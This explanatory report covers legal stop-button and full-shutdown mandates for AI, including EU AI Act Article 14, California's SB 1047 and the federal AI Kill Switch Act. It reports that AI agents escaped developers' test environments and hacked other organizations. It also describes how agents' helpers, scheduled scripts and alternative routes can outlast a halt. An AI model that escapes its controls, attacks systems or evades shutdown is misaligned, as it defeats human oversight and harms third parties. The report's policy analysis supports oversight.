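# Legal mandates for stop buttons and full-shutdown capability in AI systems

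## What it means to stop an AI system, and who can do it

A stop mandate is a legal requirement that people be able to interrupt an artificial intelligence (AI) system or shut it down. The European Union included one in its 2024 AI Act, for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. California's legislature passed a stricter one the same year in a bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Interest returned in mid-2026, after AI programs being tested at leading companies got onto the open internet and attacked other organizations' computers. Members of Congress and California's governor have since made new proposals.

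The press usually calls the shutdown capability these laws require a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes kill switches, or emergency shutdown systems, as means of rapidly halting a process that an organization believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have had them for decades. A refinery has one site and one operator, but an AI system may run as thousands of copies on machines that belong to several companies, and it may have started other programs before anyone thinks of stopping it. Stopping an AI system can therefore mean several different acts, which different people have the power to perform.

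### Models, systems and agents

A model is a trained program that produces outputs. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes training as an optimization problem, a search for the parameters, or weights, that minimize the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. Training produces a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model, and copying the file is no harder than copying any other file of its size.

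An AI system combines a model, which does nothing by itself, with the software, tools and interface through which people use it. EU law also treats the model as a component of the system, a division that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls "somewhat artificial." People frequently adapt general-purpose models to specific applications, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, so one model may support a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's note-taking software. Switching off the model stops all three, but switching off only the chatbot leaves the other two running.

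An instance is a running copy of a model or agent, and inference is the computing it does to produce an output. A developer with many customers runs many instances at once.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Most agents work as a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model returns text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The software performs that action, adds the result to the description and sends it all back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or someone interrupts the loop. The loop and the model often run on different companies' machines, so stopping the loop and switching off the model are separate operations.

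Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to place forty orders for parts. By four in the afternoon, the agent has placed twenty of them. It has also started two helper agents, one to collect quotes for the remaining parts and one to email suppliers about delivery dates. At midnight, a short script it scheduled on the furniture maker's server will pay for every order on the books. Then a manager notices that the quantities in the orders are ten times too large.

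### Three ways to reach a model

What anyone can do about this depends partly on where the model runs. In the most common arrangement, the furniture maker's software sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers. The weights stay with the developer, who can refuse the requests or switch the model off.

In a second arrangement, the model runs on computers that a separate cloud company rents out. Some cloud companies offer other developers' models to their own customers. The cloud company's staff can close an account or shut down instances. The developer's direct control depends on its contract with the cloud company and on how the two have set up the service.

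The furniture maker might instead have chosen an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. If it runs the model on its own computers, the developer has no control over that copy and may not know it exists. If it rents bare machines from a cloud company, the cloud company can turn them off but may not know what is running on them.

### Five acts of stopping

*Interrupting one task.* When the manager presses stop in the agent's interface, the agent's loop ends. Anyone the furniture maker has put in charge of the agent can do this, wherever the model runs. The twenty orders stand because they are already in the suppliers' books. The two helpers stop only if the software passes the halt on to them, and a helper that runs as a separate process with its own loop may carry on. The script still makes its payment at midnight. Tsipursky argues in *Broadband's AI Safety Test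 Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that the same problem affects agents that manage telecom networks, where halting the visible interface achieves little if queued changes and delegated tasks can still go through.

The EU's stop-button provision separates two abilities. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one item covers deciding to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and the next covers interrupting the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The manager needs the second ability to stop the agent, and something closer to the first to cancel the twenty wrong orders. In a safe state, the stopped system causes no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. If the agent has bought table tops but not the legs yet, a halt at order twenty leaves the firm with stock it cannot use, and somebody has to deal with that by hand.

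*Removing tools or permissions.* The firm's IT department or the supplier that runs the ordering site can revoke the agent's login, and the bank can block the payment card. The developer usually can't do either, since none of these accounts belong to it. The agent keeps running and sending requests that the ordering site refuses, and the model may well produce another route to the same goal. For example, the second helper still has a mailbox, and suppliers accept orders by email. Tsipursky proposes that any delegated task inherit the limits of the agent that started it, which would close that gap if the software enforced it. The midnight script is also a problem if it has its own credentials.

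Revoking the agent's access to the site also prevents it from cancelling orders there, so the manager will have to telephone twenty suppliers.

*Cutting off users.* A developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, can close the furniture maker's account. The loop then gets an error the next time it requests a step, and so do both helpers if they use that account. In this respect, closing the account is more thorough than the manager's own button, but it does not affect the midnight script, which runs without a model, or the orders. Other customers' agents keep running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI companies to keep several such abilities, lists ending user access separately from suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use.

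Cutting off customers does not stop the AI systems a company runs for itself. This is a serious limit, because the incidents of mid-2026 began in companies' own tests. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped from the testing environments of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers.

*Ending all instances on a company's machines.* The developer can terminate every copy running on the servers it controls, including copies used in its own tests. A cloud company can do the same on its own servers. This is probably what most people picture when they hear "kill switch". Every customer loses the model at once, including hospitals that depend on it, whether or not anything was wrong with their use of it. For that reason, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider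 the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

After such a shutdown, the weights remain on disk, and the company can restart the model on its own schedule. Instances on other companies' machines keep running, as does the midnight script. The bill requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did, so shutdown under the bill cannot mean deletion. Its meaning is otherwise unclear, because the bill lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate actions and defines neither.

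Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system without the company's cooperation. Officials would first have to find the machines. On-site backup power could then keep the machines running, as it did for data centers that lost their connection to the grid in two recent events.

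*Deleting or recalling copies.* A developer can erase its own weight files and require the hosts it has contracts with to erase theirs. Instances that have already loaded the weights into memory keep running, so somebody has to end them too. With an open-weight model, the developer can take down the download page, which prevents some future copies but does not affect copies people already have. If the furniture maker runs a downloaded copy, its agent goes on buying parts whatever the developer deletes. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California officials acknowledge in their November 2026 report that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

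In the example, a plain script on the firm's own server makes the midnight payment, and only people with access to that server or to the bank account can prevent it. Even if an AI developer did everything in its power by five o'clock, the money would still go out.

### A duty to be able to stop, and an order to stop

Laws on stopping AI systems provide for both stop duties and shutdown orders, which news reports tend to conflate. A stop duty requires a company to have and keep the ability to interrupt or shut down a system. A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to use that ability. The duty applies at all times, while an order comes only when an official decides that something has gone wrong.

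*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a House bill with these two parts. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. California's recommendations also pair verified shutdown protocols for companies with state power to order an immediate shutdown. Article 14 of the EU's law imposes a duty but does not include a government power to order a shutdown.

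A law can require companies to be able to stop their AI systems without letting officials order a stop, or the reverse, but each measure is weaker alone. With only the requirement, the company decides when to stop, and stopping loses it customers and revenue. If officials can order a stop but the law doesn't require companies to prepare for one, the order may go to a company that has never built or tested a way to comply. Neither half of the House bill would apply to the furniture maker, because the bill covers companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. If its AI supplier were ordered to stop, the furniture maker would only see an error message.

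### The sequence so far

- 2024: The European Union adopted the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them. High-risk systems are those in the uses that the Act regulates most heavily, among them hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have made developers of the largest models build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts. In 2025 he signed a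 milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It has no kill-switch requirement.
- Mid-2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, in the words of Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Similar disclosures about Anthropic's agents followed.
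- 23 July 2026: Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House of Representatives numbered it H.R. 9917.
- 18 September 2026: Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California law, including a way to require the kill switch that he had turned down two years earlier.
- 18 November 2026: California published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping test environments as part of the reason for it. The recommendations bind nobody yet. State legislators can turn them into bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and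 governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he wants "real shutdown authority" in law.

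## The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, headed "Human oversight", lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The stop button appears in the last item, which is one line long. The article is already law, but the first companies don't have to comply until 2 December 2027, and the rest until 2 August 2028. How much the stop provision requires depends on the surrounding text and on the phrase "safe state", which the Act does not define.

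### What providers must build

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The word "effectively" ought to rule out controls that are unusable in practice, such as a halt command that needs an administrator's password when only clerks are on duty. Article 14 covers oversight only while a system is in use, for example in an office, a hospital or a power station, and the Act separately exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. It would not have required a stop button in the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped in 2026.

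Paragraph 3 of Article 14 lets providers use either or both of two kinds of safeguard. They can build a measure into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", or specify a measure for the deployer to apply. In a program that ranks job applicants, a button that ends a ranking run is a built-in measure, while an instruction to send no rejection letter until a recruiter has approved it is a measure for the deployer. A company could therefore in principle meet part of Article 14 with instructions in the manual. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

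The Act requires overseers to have all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so on the plain wording no high-risk system automatically needs a stop button. The maker of a tool that only sorts documents into folders could argue that being able to close the program is enough. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's approach with the industrial safety rule ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, which leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out what is acceptable. The provider first judges whether its own stop control is adequate, and an authority may later disagree.

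### Overriding an output and halting a system

Three of the five abilities are for recognizing problems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and interpret the system's output correctly. The other two, items (d) and (e), are for responding to problems.

Item (d) lets overseers override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", or decide not to use the system at all. For example, a recruiter who thinks a ranking tool has misjudged a candidate can move her up the list while the tool continues to rank the others. This power is enough wherever a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

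An agent that sends emails or a controller that opens a circuit breaker has already acted by the time anyone reads its output, and some of those actions can't be reversed. Item (e) matters for these systems because it covers the ability to intervene in their operation, or to interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that they halt in a safe state.

Because item (e) uses "or", a provider might claim that a system which allows intervention need not allow stopping. Intervening can mean much less than stopping, such as lowering a threshold or taking one function offline. Recital 73, in the Act's non-binding preamble, favors a stricter reading. It describes systems that respond to the human operator and have built-in operational constraints they cannot override. For a highly autonomous agent, adjustment without a halt seems unlikely to be "appropriate".

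Item (e) is also local. It puts the ability in the hands of the deployer's staff, who can halt the system in front of them. Nothing in Article 14 obliges the provider to be able to end every customer's instances at once. Article 20 comes closer, because a provider that finds its high-risk system in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. But that is a duty to act after discovering a fault, and the Act leaves the technical means to the provider. (Authorities have their own powers to restrict or recall systems.)

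### How machine builders define a safe stop

Engineers who build factory machines have had detailed rules on stopping for decades, and those rules give the best available guide to what "a halt in a safe state" might require. The international standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850. It draws on three stop categories from a companion standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1:

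- In a category 0 stop, the machine's drives lose power immediately. Moving parts coast to rest, or mechanical brakes catch them.
- In a category 1 stop, the drives keep power long enough to bring the machine to rest under control, and then lose it.
- In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on.

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them based on the machine's risks. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses because it leaves the power on, so the drive could start moving again.

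Cutting the power immediately is often not the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy spindle without power may keep turning for minutes, whereas its motor could brake it in seconds. An electromagnet that loses current drops the steel plate it was carrying. EU machinery law therefore requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to trigger protective movements where the machine needs them. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

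Two other machinery rules carry over well to AI. Releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection, never a replacement for them.

The analogy is weaker in one respect. A machine's designer can usually work out the safe positions in advance, but the safe state for software that acts in the world depends on what the system has already done.

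### Safe states in three systems

Suppose an employer runs 600 applications through a ranking tool, and after 350 a recruiter notices that it marks down anyone with a gap in their employment. The program can stop between any two applications without endangering anybody. But if the firm still uses the 350 scores, stopping does little for the people the tool marked down, and if it drops the 250 unscored applicants, it treats them unfairly too. In the safe state, which is mostly administrative, nobody acts on the scores, recruiters read all 600 applications, and the firm withdraws any automatic rejections. A button that only ends the run achieves none of this, which depends instead on the power to reverse outputs in item (d) and on the employer's own procedures.

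In an electricity grid, by contrast, the halt itself is the danger. Operators have to match generation to consumption from second to second. If demand is rising when someone switches off an AI controller that adjusts the output of power plants and batteries, the plants stay at their last settings and supply falls behind. If the gap grows large enough, protective equipment starts disconnecting generators or customers. A category 0 stop could therefore cause the blackout that oversight was supposed to prevent. In a safe state, the equipment keeps running, a simpler conventional controller or a human operator takes over, and the AI system can no longer send commands. That fallback has to be in place beforehand and needs current data on the grid's condition. Staff also need to remember how to run the grid by hand, which gets harder the better the AI controller works.

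An agent halted mid-transaction falls somewhere between the two. For example, a bank might use an agent to assess loan applications and pay out approved loans. If an employee presses stop after the agent has registered a contract but before it has transferred the money, and the software simply kills the process, the customer owes money she never received.

Databases solve part of this problem by grouping changes into a transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. Transactions cover the bank's own records, but not an email that has been sent or a payment that has reached another bank. For each kind of agent action that a transaction can't cover, the provider has to prepare a compensating step, such as a cancellation or a refund. A safe halt would then mean that no new step begins, the software completes or undoes the current one, helper agents and scheduled jobs stop, and someone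 receives a list of anything left unresolved.

A controlled stop of this kind takes time, and an agent that is asked to wind up its own work can keep misbehaving in the meantime. Ordinary software should probably cut the connection to the model and then wind up the work itself. Providers may also want to offer an immediate stop for cases where the agent is doing more damage than a half-finished transaction would. Article 14 permits either kind of stop, and choosing between them requires the same risk assessment that a machine designer makes when choosing between category 0 and category 1.

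### The deployer's duties

Article 14 gives people the ability to stop a system but does not tell anyone to use it. That duty falls on the deployer, under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. Authority is the most relevant requirement for stopping a system, because an overseer who has to ask a manager first will often be too late. Deployers may otherwise organize oversight as they like, and Article 26 sets no minimum number of overseers, no limit on how many systems one person may watch and no response time.

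Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) "without undue delay". Grammatically, that phrase applies only to informing, so suspension has no separate deadline, though a deployer that reported a danger and kept the system running would have a hard time defending itself. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The bank in the example could meet its monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it.

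The Act sets stricter terms for police use of facial recognition on recorded footage. When officers use it to search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. If authorization is refused, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

### Whether overseers step in

A stop button relies on somebody noticing the problem and acting before the harm is done. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, doubts that people can do this as reliably as the law's supporters assume. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," he told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He argued that overseers may follow a recommendation against their own judgment or distrust a system that is right. He added that there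 was little research on how to improve the way professionals such as judges respond to AI advice.

There is more research on the failure itself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students could see instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it.

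Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was not. Very experienced readers dropped from 82 percent to 46 percent, even though they had plenty of the "competence" and "training" that Article 26 requires.

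These experiments measure whether people override a bad output, which is item (d). Speed matters more for item (e), and some of the clearest evidence on it comes from driving. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take back control from the car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds.

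In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems and shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Article 14 does not explicitly require such evidence, although a regulator or court could read "effectively" as requiring it.

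None of these studies put a person in charge of an AI agent with a stop button, so they cannot give a failure rate for Article 14. A stop button is still useful when something other than the overseer's own attention reveals a problem, such as an alarm or a complaint from a rejected applicant. It is least useful against fast harm, because an agent that takes dozens of actions a minute may have finished before an alert employee has read the first line of its log. Spending limits or required approval before irreversible steps would protect better against such harm.

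### Which systems need a stop

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU product legislation and needs a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices and lifts do. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The grid controller is on that list only if it is a safety component. Since a 2026 amendment, the term covers components meant to prevent risks to health and safety and those whose failure would endanger people or property, but not software that only improves efficiency. A controller that only reduces fuel costs might therefore need no stop under Article 14, but one whose failure could cut power to a hospital would.

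The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on the use the provider intends. The furniture maker's purchasing agent is not high-risk, because buying table legs is not on the list of high-risk uses. The same agent is high-risk if a provider sells it for ranking carpenters who apply for jobs. If the furniture maker decides on its own to use the agent that way, the firm may take on the provider's duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that keeping a person in the process does not avoid the classification.

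The draft guidelines assess linked AI agents together. In a passage that the compliance company Enzai quotes, they extend this principle to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided the linked parts together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring decision among four agents. If the group counts as one system, the stop apparently has to reach the whole group, including the helpers that the first agent started.

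Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant would also count as high-risk if its provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Read strictly, this would bring many office assistants under Article 14. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was taking comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

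Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model on its own is not an AI system. There is some logic to this, since a company that supplies only the weights doesn't know whether its model will rank job applicants or balance a power grid, and so can't say what a safe halt would be. A separate chapter of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025.

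Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The code has no counterpart to the stop button. It deals with stopping mainly as part of risk assessment, in which signatories must consider "loss of control", including people losing the ability to shut a model down. If a signatory judges the risks of its model unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead, which can include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Signatories must also allocate four responsibilities for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None of these commitments requires a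 company to rehearse a shutdown.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

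The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's draft guidelines do not address it either, because they cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements, which would be the natural place to explain "safe state".

The Omnibus changed where Article 14 applies. It moved machinery to a part of the Act where most provisions, including Article 14, don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The oversight rules for an AI-controlled robot arm will then be in the same annex as the rules on its emergency stop. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own legislation already gives at least equal protection. It has until 2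 August 2027 to specify those cases.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test applies to the type and model, so a provider may keep selling new units of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer that buys a ranking tool launched in November 2027 could keep using it for years without an Article 14 stop, provided nobody significantly changes the design.

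## Full shutdown in California's vetoed SB 1047

Article 14 gives the people using a system the power to stop it, but that power does not extend to copies running elsewhere. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to be able to stop its training and every copy under the developer's control, including copies customers were using. Legislators rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" at least three times in seven months, mostly because they struggled to settle whose copies it should include.

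### Which models the bill covered

The final text of SB 1047 applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, that meant any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. The bill also set the minimum speed of a "computing cluster" at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that theoretical maximum would need more than eleven days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

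To be covered by the bill, a model's training had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, a developer can use almost twice as much computing before the bill applies. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

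The bill also dealt with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less would have had no duties as a developer, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text.

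Earlier drafts covered more models. The March 2024 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analyzed, applied to models above 10^26 operations and to models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well, so a cheaper model could have been covered if it was good enough. In June, Wiener, the San Francisco senator who wrote the bill, replaced the performance test with the cost threshold. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he stressed that the bill concerned models that, as far as he knew, did not exist yet.

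### What the developer had to be able to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training, of the covered model if the developer controlled it, and of "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so the duty would have extended to the instances that served customers. This amounts to ending all training runs and all instances on the company's machines, though the developer could have kept the weights.

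Because the duty began before training, it would have applied to tests of unfinished models, which developers often run with tools and some freedom to act. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, pointed out that an earlier draft banned risky models from commercial and public use but did not mention private use. The shutdown duty was not limited to commercial and public use. It would probably have covered the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped in 2026, since both companies' leading models are likely to be above the thresholds.

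The bill did not define "promptly." It also left the method to the developer, who could have cut power to the machines, ended the processes or revoked the credentials that let the software run.

In August, legislators added a requirement that developers take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a full shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as assets and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. For example, a hospital group might be using a model to route ambulances when the developer discovers that other instances of the model are attacking a bank. The developer could warn the hospitals and wait ten minutes, or shut the model down immediately if it judged the attack too serious to wait. The bill required the developer to consider the disruption to ambulances but did not specify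 which option to choose.

This rule is weaker than the EU's "safe state" requirement. Article 14 requires the provider to consider how to halt a system safely while designing it, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider disruption only "when enacting" the shutdown. The developer would not have had to find out in advance which hospitals relied on its model or help them prepare a fallback, and a developer that first considers these risks in an emergency will probably handle them badly. The rule also mentions the risk of shutting down "particular" derivatives, which suggests that a developer could leave others running. But under the bill's definition, a shutdown is not full if any derivative under the developer's control keeps running. The rule probably meant that the developer could stagger the shutdown or choose a narrower measure instead.

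### Who decided when to stop

The bill required a written safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It left the choice of conditions to the developer, so a cautious company could have promised to shut down as soon as an agent left its test environment, while another could have waited for evidence that mass casualties were imminent.

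The developer's choice of shutdown conditions would still have had legal consequences, because the bill required it to implement its protocol "as written" and put senior staff in charge of compliance. If the protocol promised a shutdown after an escape and the developer left the model running, it would have broken the law. The bill also required the developer to publish the protocol, though it could redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the Attorney General could see the full version. The developer could loosen its own conditions, but it had to publish any material change within 30 days.

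The shutdown conditions only made sense in relation to the harms that the bill was meant to prevent, which it called "critical harms":

- the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, on the same scale
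- other harms of comparable gravity

SB 1047's enforcement was weakest before a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, because the Attorney General could seek penalties only after that point. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. If a company had never built its shutdown capability but no harm or imminent risk had resulted, the state would have had to ask a court to order the company to build it. Outside auditors, whom developers would have had to hire every year from 2026, might have discovered the missing capability first.

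### How the definition narrowed

Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) on 7 February 2024. Under that version, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, every copy of it and every model derived from it on any equipment in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Machines that somebody else provided remotely by agreement counted too.

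The bill defined "person" as almost any individual or private organization. On the broadest reading, the developer had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The "person" could also be read more narrowly as whoever carries out the shutdown, so that the definition of full shutdown covers only that person's own machines. A developer deciding whether to publish its weights would probably not have wanted to risk $100 million on the narrower reading.

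That draft, however, required shutdown capability for a model only until its developer made a "positive safety determination" and certified it under penalty of perjury. This was a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Later drafts called the finding a "limited duty exemption".

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that, after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, Wiener amended it to address industry groups' concerns. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, full shutdown applied only to machines that the original developer or a computing cluster operator owned, controlled or had in its custody. A new exclusion covered models obtained under a license that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This describes the usual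 open-weight release, in which anyone who accepts the standard terms may download the file.

The exclusion was poorly drafted. Many customers of closed models also accept standard terms without negotiating, so it could arguably have covered their access too. On that reading, the bill would not have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they could stop most easily.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed a definition that covered fewer copies, replacing the license test with a test of who controlled the copy. A full shutdown would now end "any" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, so the duty now applied to every covered model, and a developer could no longer avoid it by certifying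 that its model was safe.

The committee's drafting had two flaws that remained in the California Legislature's text of 3 July. Because the definition used "any", a developer that could stop only its training runs might have claimed full-shutdown capability. More seriously for open-weight developers, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, which suggests that downloaded copies were exempt, but a cautious lawyer could still ask whether the downloaded file was also "a covered model".

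The August amendments fixed both problems. "Any" became "all", and the limit to what the developer controlled now applied to the model too. Legislators also dropped a planned regulator, removed the perjury provision and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The amendments followed sustained pressure from AI companies. Anthropic had told Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July that it could support the bill if legislators changed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

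One of these changes seems to have introduced a new mistake. The drafters also added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative, so that a fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a developer's own cheaply fine-tuned copy unless the developer had combined it with other software. Most commercial products combine a model with other software, so the mistake would probably have mattered little to the shutdown duty. The bill's supporters plainly intended to include cheap modifications, and their summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

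### The open-source objection

Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, wrote that the bill would jeopardize open-source models. In a commentary for Fortune in August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li directed the same complaint at the "kill switch" in particular. The argument from the shutdown duty goes like this:

1. The bill requires a developer to be able to shut down every copy and derivative of its model.
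2. A developer that has published its weights cannot shut down the copies that other people have downloaded.
3. So a developer that publishes the weights of a covered model cannot comply.
4. Developers will therefore stop publishing the weights of their largest models, and the researchers and small companies that build on them will lose access.

Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. The Los Angeles Times reported Meta's figure of 20 million downloads of Llama 3 between April and August 2024, and Meta had no way to shut down those copies. A developer could ship software that requires its permission before each run, but users can load the same weights into software without that check.

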